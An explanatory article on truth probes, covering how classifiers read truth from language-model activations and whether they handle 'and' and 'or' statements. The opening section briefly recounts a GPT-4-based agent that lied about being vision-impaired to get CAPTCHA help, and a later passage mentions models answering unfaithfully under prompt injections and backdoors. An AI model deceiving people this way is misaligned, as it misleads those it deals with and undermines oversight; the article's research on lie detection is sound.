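# How language models represent the truth of "and" and "or" statements: composition from the parts, and what it means for reading credences from activations

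## Truth probes and compound statements

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and predicts whether a statement in that text is true. Researchers have built such probes since about 2022. The better ones separate true from false almost perfectly on short factual claims like "The city of Paris is in France". Far less is clear about sentences that join two such claims with "and" or "or".

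Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, call a statement atomic when it makes a single claim and compound when it joins atomic statements with "and" (conjunction) or "or" (disjunction). The atomic statements in a compound are its parts. Compounds are a good test of a probe because the truth or falsity of the parts determines whether the whole is true. A probe that tracks truth should therefore get compounds right, but one that tracks something merely correlated with truth in its training data may well get them wrong.

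### What truth probes are for

People want truth probes because a model's output is an unreliable guide to what the model takes to be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, attribute this to training. A model trained on human text can learn to repeat human mistakes, and a model rewarded for raters' approval can learn to produce errors that the raters don't notice. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person's help with a CAPTCHA by pretending to be vision-impaired. The agent's written reasoning revealed that lie, but probes are meant for cases where no text does.

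Burns and colleagues describe the goal as learning "what language models know, distinct from what they say", and they tested this on a small scale. When they began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of a probe on the same model's activations rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. Such work needs access to activations, so it relies on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models in the studies of compound statements have between 2 and 70 billion parameters.

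Philosophy gives a further reason to study compound statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, note that formal theories assign degrees of belief to whole families of statements, including logical combinations of their members. Anything that counts as a belief should therefore behave sensibly across those combinations.

### Truth tables for "and" and "or"

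*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) includes the example "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany", shortened here. Changing the countries produces four cases, because each half can be true or false.

| First part | Second part | Truth of the parts | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Dortmund is in Germany | true, true | true | true |
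| Paris is in France | Dortmund is in Spain | true, false | false | true |
| Paris is in Italy | Dortmund is in Germany | false, true | false | true |
| Paris is in Italy | Dortmund is in Spain | false, false | false | false |

"And" and "or" are truth-functional, meaning that the truth value of the compound depends only on the truth values of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats disjunction as a function that takes a pair of truth values and returns one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives "necessarily" as an example of an operator that isn't truth-functional. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Someone is reading an article in a philosophy encyclopedia" are both true, but only the first is still true with "necessarily" in front of it.

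The "or" in the table is inclusive, so an "or" statement is also true when both parts are true. Marks and Tegmark use "or" in this sense, with the template "It is the case either that … or that …". Their conjunctions use the template "It is the case both that … and that …". They chose whether each part was true independently of the other, so if half the parts had been true, a quarter of the conjunctions and three quarters of the disjunctions would have been true. To make half the compounds of each kind true, they made each part of a conjunction true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71) and each part of a disjunction true with probability 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29).

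### From a sentence to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using that vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study by Poulis and colleagues, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A sentence of twelve tokens therefore yields 384 vectors, and the usual truth probe reads only one of them.

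Most studies read the vector at the last token of the statement, because the model computes each vector only from the text up to that point. In the running example, the vector at "France" cannot contain anything about Dortmund, which comes later. The first vector that can reflect both parts is the one at "Germany".

Marks and Tegmark also tested which positions in the prompt affected the model's answer. They took a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago, replaced its activations one at a time with those from a matching true statement about Toronto, and recorded how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The replacements that mattered were at the city's name, the statement's last word, its full stop, and the very end of the prompt. They chose the full stop over the last word because vectors at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that all those ending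 in "China" formed one cluster whether true or not.

Choosing a layer is harder. For each layer, Bao and colleagues calculate the ratio of the gap between true and false statements to the spread within each group, then choose the layer where this ratio is highest. Poulis and colleagues object that the peak layer varies by task and that truth directions change with depth, so a finding at one layer may not hold at another.

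### How a probe finds a direction

Write h for the activation vector. A linear probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, the product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. A score of zero gives p = 0.5, the usual cutoff between "false" and "true".

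The vector w is a direction in activation space, s measures how far along it a statement lies, and b sets the cutoff between true and false. When true and false statements separate along w, researchers call w a truth direction. Some researchers drop b and instead subtract the mean activation μ of the training statements from every h. This is equivalent to setting b = −w·μ, so the cutoff depends on the training data. If the activations of compound statements are shifted along w relative to the training statements, many compounds can fall on the wrong side of the cutoff even if w ranks the true ones above the false ones.

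Logistic regression fits w and b to statements labelled y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false. It minimises the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a penalty that grows large when the probe is confident and wrong. Marks and Tegmark describe a weakness of this method. If the statements also vary in another feature whose direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference. The resulting w classifies the training data well but does not point along the truth direction.

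Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation. It sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and false statements. For test statements of the same kind as the training statements, they add a correction, Σ⁻¹, giving p = σ(wᵀΣ⁻¹h), where σ is the sigmoid, h is the statement's activation and Σ is the covariance of activations around their own group's mean. For other test sets, including compound statements, they omit Σ⁻¹. In the larger models they tested, the mass-mean probe classified statements about as well as logistic regression, and shifting activations along its direction usually changed the model's answers more than shifting them along the logistic regression direction.

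Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, is the method of Burns and colleagues, and it uses no truth labels at all. It starts from contrast pairs: the same question with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and with the answer "No" (x⁻). Because the two texts differ in an obvious way, the method first subtracts the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them and does likewise for the "No" texts. It then searches for w and b that make the sum of two penalties small:

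- consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term requires the probabilities of opposite answers to add up to one. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would satisfy this term, but the confidence term rules that out.

Neither penalty depends on which statements are true, so CCS leaves open which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the better one. They add that conjunctions could in principle identify the correct labelling. A conjunction with one part from each end must be false, so the end where it falls is the one that means "false". The larger difficulty is that properties other than truth can satisfy the penalties. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on plain sentences and their negations and got accuracies of 50 to 57 per cent, usually because the probe had learned to detect the negation.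 *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reports the same kind of failure with other prominent features of the text.

### What AUROC measures and ignores

Most studies of compound statements report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near 0 means the probe scores the false statement higher in almost every such pair.

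AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, any transformation that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether the cutoff is in the right place or whether statements given a probability of 0.8 are true about 80% of the time. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes kept their ranking of medical statements when the style of the text changed, but a cutoff tuned on one style did not carry over to another.

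The omission matters a lot for compound statements. A probe that counted the true parts would give the four rows of the table scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Every true conjunction would score 2 and every false one less, so the AUROC for conjunctions would be 1.0. The AUROC for disjunctions would also be 1.0, because every true disjunction would score at least 1 and every false one 0. But the score wouldn't depend on the connective, and no single cutoff would work for both kinds of statement, because "and" needs one between 1 and 2 and "or" needs one between 0 and 1.

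Middling AUROCs can also be misleading. A probe that judges the first part perfectly and ignores the second would score about 0.79 on conjunctions in the same mix as Marks and Tegmark's. It would give every true conjunction a high score, but it would give the same high score to the 41 per cent of false conjunctions whose first part is true. Its AUROC would be about 0.79 on disjunctions too. Bao and colleagues count transfer to compounds as successful on any topic where AUROC exceeds 0.5, so this probe would easily pass.

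### Transfer, composition and credence

Discussions of these results tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

A transfer test evaluates a probe by training it on atomic statements, applying it unchanged to compounds, and checking how well it ranks or classifies them. We cannot infer from success how the model produced the signal, as the part-counting probe shows. The probe might also fail even though the model computes the truth of compounds correctly, because the model stores it along a different direction.

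Composition concerns how the model itself computes the truth of a compound statement. According to Bao and colleagues, judging a compound would involve establishing whether each part is true, interpreting the connective, and applying it to the two results. Evidence that a model does this has to come from its internal computation. For instance, researchers can look for separate representations of each part's truth, then alter one to see whether the model's verdict on the compound changes as the truth table requires.

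The probability a probe outputs may not be the model's credence, or degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a stock forecaster who does well by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. All the forecaster's information comes from the uncle, but the forecasts are the opposite of his opinions. Similarly, training penalises the probe for bad probabilities but changes nothing in the model, so the probe's outputs can be accurate without matching what the model believes. For an output to count as a credence, Levinstein and Herrmann add a condition proposed by the philosopher Harding, that the model must itself use the pattern the probe has found. The problem is worst for CCS, which penalises unconfident outputs however unsure the model is. A CCS probe that returned 0.6 and 0.4 for a contrast pair would incur a confidence penalty of 0.16, which it could cut to 0.0001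 by returning 0.99 and 0.01. For compound statements, credences should also obey the laws of probability, which forbid, for example, a higher credence in "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" than in either part.

### Three views of what the probes find

According to the shared-direction view, a sufficiently capable model encodes the truth of every kind of statement along one direction, so a probe trained on atomic statements should also work on compound ones. Marks and Tegmark hold that such a direction emerges as models grow, and Bao and colleagues agree, but only for more capable models.

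On the composition view, the model keeps the truth of each part available and combines the two to get the truth of the whole. Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026) defend this view for conjunctions in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*. Their evidence is that they could decode the truth of individual parts separately from the whole, and could change the whole by intervening on a part.

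According to the simpler-signal view, probes detect a property that coincides with truth in the training data but differs from it elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann list candidates such as "true and commonly believed". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many existing lie-detection probes strongly track compliance with instructions or the likelihood of the response.

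A simpler signal would still have to come from something the model computes. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), classifiers given only short runs of words from the statements scored close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets.

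## The view that single and compound statements share one truth direction

Marks and Tegmark argue that small language models represent surface features of a text, such as which words it contains, and that larger ones represent more abstract properties that very different sentences can share. Truth would be one of these properties. "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" are about different topics, but both are true, and so is the sentence that joins them with "and". On the shared-direction view, a capable model therefore represents the truth of all three in the same way. Bao and colleagues expect the same because a consistent representation of truth should depend on a sentence's meaning rather than its syntax.

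This view concerns where a model represents its assessment of a statement and leaves open how the model reaches that assessment. It is therefore compatible with composition, since a model could assess two parts separately, apply "and", and then represent the result along the direction it uses for single statements. If the view is right, a truth direction found using single statements should also distinguish true compounds from false ones, and should do so better as models become more capable.

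### Size, depth and abstraction

Marks and Tegmark first looked for this pattern by plotting activations from LLaMA-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They plotted each set of statements along the two directions in which its activations varied most. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups, for conjunctions as well as for single claims.

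Whether true and false statements separated along the same direction in two sets depended on the size of the model. The clearest case is the pair of sets "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false in both sets, but in opposite directions. Only the 70B model separated them in the same direction in both sets.

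The proposed explanation for the middle stage is that models also represent a second feature, which can be more or less prominent than truth. For example, a model may represent the close association between "Beijing" and "China". This association correlates with truth in affirmative statements like "The city of Beijing is in China" and correlates inversely with truth in negated statements like "The city of Beijing is not in China". If association is more prominent, true statements separate from false ones in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement. If truth is more prominent, they separate in the same direction, and if both are prominent, the two directions can be at right angles. On this account, truth would become more prominent than other features as models grow.

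A similar pattern seems to appear across the layers of a single model. In the 13B model, early layers did not separate true statements from false ones. Separation then emerged quickly, but in later layers for conjunctions than for simple statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model builds up its understanding in stages, which fits the idea that it must evaluate the parts before the whole. However, they plotted the conjunctions on axes fitted to the conjunctions themselves, so the plots show that true and false conjunctions separate, but not whether they do so along the direction for single statements. Poulis and colleagues also found that transfer depends on depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 but transferred to another sentence form only in the middle layers, and transfer broke down on counting tasks.

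### Transfer to compounds about cities

For their transfer tests, Marks and Tegmark made 1,500 conjunctions and 1,500 disjunctions from a set of 1,496 statements about cities, using the templates and sampling rates described earlier. They drew the two parts independently, so the truth of one part does not predict the truth of the other. In the set of city statements, each city appears once with its real country and once with a false one. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" might have been true more often than not.

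Compound statements were used only as test data, except that a logistic regression probe was also trained on each test set to show the best achievable result. The transfer tests used probes trained on city statements or number comparisons, with or without their opposites, using logistic regression, mass-mean or CCS. Probes generally transferred well in the two larger models. For instance, those trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95 per cent of Spanish translation statements correctly with all three methods.

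Most of that success is on single statements, though. The main text averages accuracy over test sets, and an appendix breaks it down in heat maps, where compounds make up two of eleven rows. The most informative entries are for probes trained on statements about numbers and tested on compounds about cities, because the two sets share no facts and hardly any wording. When a probe is trained on city statements, its training data already includes the facts in the compounds.

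The wording of the compounds barely predicts whether they are true. The wording-only classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* reached an accuracy of 0.56 on the conjunctions and 0.53 on the disjunctions, where guessing gives 0.5. The paper also repeated some of the transfer tests with wording alone, and a wording classifier trained on number comparisons scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, against 0.97 for the probes. None of the repeated tests had compounds as the target, but the low scores within each compound set make surface wording an unlikely explanation for good transfer to compounds.

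Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes detected probable text. They generated 10,000 passages of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and trained new probes to distinguish the two. These probes accurately separated true from false Spanish translations, where truth and text probability correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. So the models represent something relevant to truth beyond how probable the text is.

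Compounds are a weaker test than they look against rival explanations of this kind. All the parts in the two sets are affirmative, so association and truth always coincide within a part. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" contains two closely associated pairs, while a false conjunction contains one or none. A signal that added up the associations would therefore rank every conjunction correctly, and every disjunction too.

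Marks and Tegmark make this problem worse by subtracting the average activation instead of fitting a constant b. If each test set is centred on its own average, the cutoff becomes that set's average score. The probe from the previous section, which only counts true parts, would then score 100 per cent on both sets without any information about the connective. Conjunctions have an average of 2 × 0.71 ≈ 1.41 true parts, so the cutoff falls between 1 and 2, as "and" requires. Disjunctions have an average of 2 × 0.29 ≈ 0.59, so it falls between 0 and 1, as "or" requires. Someone judging a single new compound would have no balanced set of similar sentences to average.

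### A second direction for polarity

The best-known trouble for a shared direction is that probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on statements with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), trace this to a second direction that accompanies the general one. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write the idea as an equation for the activation of a statement:

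h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the set the statement belongs to, and τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when polarity does.

The equation explains why a probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. True and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a mass-mean probe trained on them points along t_G + t_P. True and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P), so the gap between the probe's scores for them is proportional to (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|². If the two vectors have the same length, the probe cannot tell true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, it scores the false ones higher. Training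 on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the t_P terms and leaves t_G, which may be why Marks and Tegmark got better transfer when they added opposites to the training data.

Bürger and colleagues used this idea to build a probe called TTPD ("Training of Truth and Polarity Direction"). As *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the method first learns t_G and t_P from labelled statements, then uses logistic regression to find a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. Finally, it reduces each activation to two numbers and fits another logistic regression to them. TTPD was 94 per cent accurate at classifying simple statements and 95 per cent accurate at detecting lies in more realistic conversations, but neither figure is for compound statements.

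Bürger and colleagues made separate sets of 500 conjunctions and 500 disjunctions on each of six topics: cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors, and assorted scientific facts. Long and colleagues reuse this method and describe it in detail. The conjunctions follow Marks and Tegmark's template and sampling rule. Most of the disjunctions instead give two endings for one subject, such as Azerbaijan and Russia as possible locations of the city of Korla. The first ending sampled is right half the time, the second is always wrong, and the two appear in random order.

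That design produces disjunctions with two true parts only for scientific facts, where whole statements were sampled independently. The other five topics lack this row of the truth table, so good results on them cannot show that a model treats "or" as inclusive. The design also joins only affirmative statements. A sentence such as "Paris is in France and Dortmund is not in Spain" has one affirmative part and one negated part, but the equation has a single polarity p for the whole statement, so it does not determine how a probe should treat the sentence.

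Long and colleagues used these sets to test newer models. They trained a simplified TTPD probe and a logistic regression probe on affirmative and negated statements, then applied both to fourteen sets: conjunctions and disjunctions on the six topics, plus two collections of varied factual claims. With a neutral prompt, TTPD reached an average accuracy of about 86 per cent in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, while logistic regression reached 76 and 78 per cent at its best layers. In the Llama model, TTPD was most accurate at layer 16, two layers deeper than for single statements. Long and colleagues suggest that the model needs the extra layers to parse "and" and "or".

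These numbers are evidence of a common direction, but it may not be a direction for the truth of statements. The averages mix conjunctions, disjunctions and uncombined claims. More importantly, the prompt told the model to assess each statement with "True" or "False", and the probes predicted the answer the prompt called for from activations at the last token before the model's reply. Activations at that token can reflect the word the model is about to produce. In Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment, activations at the very end of the prompt already encoded the answer. Because the model uses the same two words to answer every question, a probe for "about to say True" would transfer from single statements to compounds even if the model represented their truth quite differently.

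### Training on every atomic statement

Bao and colleagues avoid that difficulty, because they read the last token of the statement and gave no instruction to judge it. They trained on atomic statements from all six topics, affirmative and negated together, and tested on conjunctions and disjunctions of the affirmative ones. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, read at layer 12. They compared four probes:

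- logistic regression
- a mass-mean probe
- a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between true and false statements
- a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can also learn curved boundaries

All four transferred to both conjunctions and disjunctions on every topic, by the paper's standard. In the charts by topic, AUROC is clearly higher for conjunctions than for disjunctions on animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish words. The paper suggests that "or" may be harder for this model to interpret.

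That standard was an AUROC above 0.5, which a probe can meet even if its output depends on only one half of each compound statement. Bao and colleagues kept the disjunctions with two endings for one subject, but wrote the subject out in both halves. A probe that detected only whether the second half was true would score 0.75 on them, because it would rank half of the true disjunctions above every false one and tie the other half with the false ones.

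Another limitation is that the training data covered all the facts in the compounds. The sizes listed by Long and colleagues add up to 3,167 affirmative statements across the six topics, or 6,334 with their negations. If the sets were the same size here, the probe was trained on 70 per cent of them, or about 4,400 statements. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, and a probe with nearly as many weights as examples can fit almost any labels, so in principle it could learn individual facts instead of a general direction.

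The negated statements make that less likely. "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" is true and its negation is false, so a probe that had only learned that Krasnodar goes with Russia would get one of them wrong. Still, this doesn't replace a test on compounds with unfamiliar facts. There is also a smaller leak, because the labels of the test sentences had some influence on the choice of layer. The chosen layer was the one that best separated true from false in a pool of atomic and compound statements.

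Bao and colleagues tested whether the probes would find a truth direction even in a model with random weights. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same probes on statements about animal classes. On held-out statements, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained model, so the direction comes from training the language model. But the control used only single statements on one topic. It also cannot show whether the trained model represents truth, association or common belief, because a model with random weights represents none of them.

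The strongest evidence for a broad notion of truth comes from question answering. The probes trained on atomic statements also worked on question-and-answer pairs, including exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of expert knowledge. They generally ranked the MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. In another test, the model gave 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions, and 55.3 per cent of the answers were correct. The support vector machine accepted 80.3 per cent of them, and 64.1 per cent of those were correct, which is a modest improvement. Still, a direction that works on both "The salmon is a fish" and trivia answers is evidently not tied to one sentence template.

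### Whether consistency grows with capability

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. Their main evidence is how well probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones. Transfer succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. They report a similar trend for conjunctions and disjunctions. The choice of probe also made little difference in the more capable models, which suggests that earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probing methods.

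Older results only partly fit this. *How High Is 0.6?* lists Marks and Tegmark's accuracies for mass-mean probes in the 13B and 70B models. Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" rose from 0.07 in the 13B model to 0.55 in the 70B model, which fits the claim, although 0.55 is barely better than guessing. But transfer from city statements to their negations fell from 0.75 to 0.37. A larger model in the same family can evidently have a less consistent direction, at least when the probe is trained on a single type of sentence.

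A model's answers also indicate its capability, which matters because a model that cannot work out whether a compound statement is true cannot store the correct truth value. Long and colleagues asked models to label statements "True" or "False". The table gives the percentage of statements that instruction-tuned models labeled correctly under the neutral prompt.

| Model | Affirmative statements | Conjunctions | Disjunctions |
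|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1 | 78.3 | 62.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 94.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 93.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2 | 94.6 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 | 93.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0 | 90.0 | 55.2 |

All six models do well on single statements, so they differ almost entirely on compounds. Larger models do much better than smaller ones in the Gemma and Llama families, but only slightly better in Qwen. When a probe transfers poorly in a small model, defenders of the shared-direction view can therefore reasonably reply that the probe may be reading the right direction while the model has the wrong answer. But unless researchers also check the model's own answer for each compound, defenders can explain away any failure by calling the model too weak.

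The results on compound statements so far all come from models released in 2023 and 2024. In 2026, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* applied the same family of probes to newer models, including Qwen 3 with up to 32 billion parameters, but it studied what models report about their own sentience. The claim that transfer improves with capability should be easy to test on stronger models, where it predicts a smaller gap between single and compound statements.

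### Evidence from changing the activations

Transfer shows that a direction carries information about truth, but to show that the model uses the direction, researchers have to change activations along it and measure the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark did this with Spanish translation statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". They scaled each probe's direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Then they added it to the activations at the end of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and recorded how far the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. A result of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as unaltered statements of the opposite truth value.

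The mass-mean direction from city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85 in the 13B model for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. In the 70B model, the effects were 0.81 and 0.95. A direction learned from cities thus changed the models' true-or-false answers about Spanish words, which is good evidence that the models use something common to both topics.

Two other results complicate this, because they show that good classification and strong influence on the output do not always go together. In the 13B model, the direction from the passages of probable and improbable text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor guide to truth. In the same model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones improved a mass-mean probe's accuracy on Spanish words but reduced its effects from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53.

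These interventions used only statements that make a single claim, so they provide no causal evidence about compound statements. The corresponding experiment would take a direction learned from such statements, apply it at the end of a false conjunction, and check whether the model then classifies the conjunction as true. Bao and colleagues ran no interventions and describe the causal role of truth directions as an open question.

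## The view that the model keeps the truth of each part and combines them

On the composition view, a model evaluates "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" by evaluating each half separately and then combining the two results. Even if the model stores its results for single and compound statements along one direction in its activations, it still needs a way to compute the result for the compound statement.

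A model may seem to need some process like this to judge new sentences correctly. Marks and Tegmark's 1,496 city statements make more than two million ordered pairs, and few of the resulting sentences can have appeared in any model's training data, so a model that judges them correctly would have to work from the parts. The order of processing also supports this view. In a sentence that begins "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in", the model processes "France" before "and", so it has probably computed whether the first part is true by the time it reaches "Dortmund".

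But a model could judge a conjunction correctly in other ways. For example, it could check the whole sentence for any city paired with the wrong country, without representing which half was false.

### The linear compositionality hypothesis

Li and colleagues defend what they call the composition view. They start with the standard linguistic notion of a proposition, which is whatever a sentence expresses that can be true or false, and argue that models can use representations of propositions compositionally.

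They decoded each conjunct's truth independently of the whole, and found that intervening on a conjunct affected the truth value of the whole. Their abstract doesn't name the models, layers, token positions or probes, and it doesn't mention controls, effect sizes or disjunctions. "Linear" seems to mean that models represent truth as a direction in activation space, not necessarily that a conjunction's score is a weighted sum of its parts' scores.

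These are the right findings to look for, but how much they support composition depends heavily on how the experiments were set up.

### Reading one part while the whole stays the same

Decoding the truth of a conjunct is harder to interpret than decoding the truth of a single statement, because a conjunct's truth is correlated with the conjunction's. Suppose the four rows of the truth table are equally common. A probe that detected only whether the whole conjunction was true could use that as its answer for the first conjunct, and it would be right in three of the four rows, or 75 per cent of the time. With Marks and Tegmark's sampling rule, it would be right 79 per cent of the time. Accuracy well above 50 per cent is therefore not evidence that the model keeps the parts separate.

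Comparing compounds with the same truth value avoids this problem. The best comparison is between "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain" and "Paris is in Italy and Dortmund is in Germany". Both conjunctions are false, both would be true with "or" in place of "and", and each contains exactly one true part. Neither a signal for the truth of the whole statement nor a count of true parts can distinguish them. A probe that distinguishes such pairs for cities it was not trained on must be reading the truth of a particular part.

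The probe's position also matters. At "France", the model has processed only the first part, so a probe that succeeds there shows no more than the probes for single statements did. Finding the truth of the first part at the last word of the compound would be more informative, because the model would have carried it forward to a position where it can evaluate the whole statement. But failing to find it there would not refute composition, because later tokens can draw directly on the activation at "France".

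The truth of the second part is hard to isolate because it becomes available at the same token as the truth of the whole conjunction. Researchers can separate the two by using only conjunctions whose first part is false. These conjunctions are all false, so if a probe can still distinguish second parts that name the right country for Dortmund from those that name the wrong one, it isn't reading the truth of the whole.

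### Keeping two claims apart

A model can represent the truth values of two claims separately only if it distinguishes the claims themselves. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" contains the same words as "Paris is in Germany and Dortmund is in France". The sentences differ only in which city is paired with which country, a relation researchers call binding.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, recovered such pairings from activations. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions, and passages that gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", their method should return a separate proposition for each person.

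The method has two stages. Linear probes at layer 20 of 40 first detect which names and attributes the passage mentions. An algorithm then assigns each attribute to the name with which it is most strongly bound. This second stage relies on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt that such activations are roughly sums of two vectors:

activation = f(word) + b(pair)

Here f(word) represents the name or attribute, and b(pair) indicates which pair it belongs to. To find where the binding vectors lie, Feng and colleagues moved the two people's binding vectors to their midpoint, after which the model could no longer reliably choose between Laos and Peru. They then looked for changes to a name's activations and a country's activations that together restored the right answer. Swapping two names' activations within the resulting subspace switched which attribute the model assigned to each name.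 This worked even in passages about three people, although Feng and colleagues had derived the subspace from passages about two.

The probes learned only from simple templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The overlap between the propositions they recovered and the correct ones was within 10 per cent of the overlap achieved by prompting the model. When prompt injections, backdoors or gender bias led the model to answer unfaithfully, the recovered propositions matched the passage more closely than the model's answers did.

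So a model can hold several propositions from one text without mixing them up, which composition requires. But these probes recover what a text asserts, whether or not it is true. Given "Dortmund is in Spain", such a probe should return the pairing of Dortmund with Spain without indicating that it is wrong. To compose truth values, the model would also have to judge whether each pairing is true and store the result.

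### Changing one part and measuring the whole

To test whether the model uses the truth of a part, a researcher can shift the activation at the end of the first part of a compound along a truth direction, as Marks and Tegmark did with single statements. The model then processes the rest of the text with the altered activation in place. The researcher checks whether the model treats the whole compound as true, based on either the model's answer or a probe at the end of the compound.

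If the model combines the parts correctly, reversing the truth of the first part should have these effects:

| First and second part before the change | After the change | Verdict with "and" | Verdict with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | false, true | true → false | stays true |
| true, false | false, false | stays false | true → false |
| false, true | true, true | false → true | stays true |
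| false, false | true, false | stays false | false → true |

The pattern follows from writing the truth values as numbers. Let a and b be the truth values of the two parts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The "and" statement then has truth value ab, and the "or" statement has truth value a + b − ab. Raising a from 0 to 1 increases ab by b and a + b − ab by 1 − b. So changing the truth of one part should matter for "and" only when the other part is true, and for "or" only when the other part is false.

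Finding that a change to one part affects the whole is much weaker evidence than finding this pattern. If the model only added up how true the parts seemed, shifting one part would move the total by the same amount in all four rows, whether "and" or "or" joined them. This would still affect the whole, and in some rows it would change the answer. Li and colleagues' second finding, as worded in their abstract, fits either pattern.

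Researchers should record the size of the shift as well as the final answer. A model that counted true parts and used a different cutoff for each connective would give all the answers in the table, even though its score shifted by the same amount in every row. In unaltered sentences, the interaction contrast, s(T,T) − s(T,F) − s(F,T) + s(F,F), is zero if the parts' contributions to the score add.

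Depending on the token where it is made, an intervention can also change the compound's score without any composition. At "Germany", the model may represent the truth of the second part and of the whole along the same direction. Each layer adds its update to the existing vector, so a shift at that token can persist into later layers and raise the compound's score directly. Shifting the first part at "France" avoids this problem, because the effect can reach the end of the compound only if the model carries it to later tokens. Researchers can test the second part the same way by putting it first in the sentence.

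Two controls are especially useful. A random shift of the same size shows how easily any disturbance changes the verdict. The second control applies the truth shift to an unrelated sentence placed before the compound. If shifting "Lima is in Peru" changes the verdict on the compound about Paris and Dortmund, the intervention affects something more general than one part of the compound.

### Truth that carries over from one sentence to another

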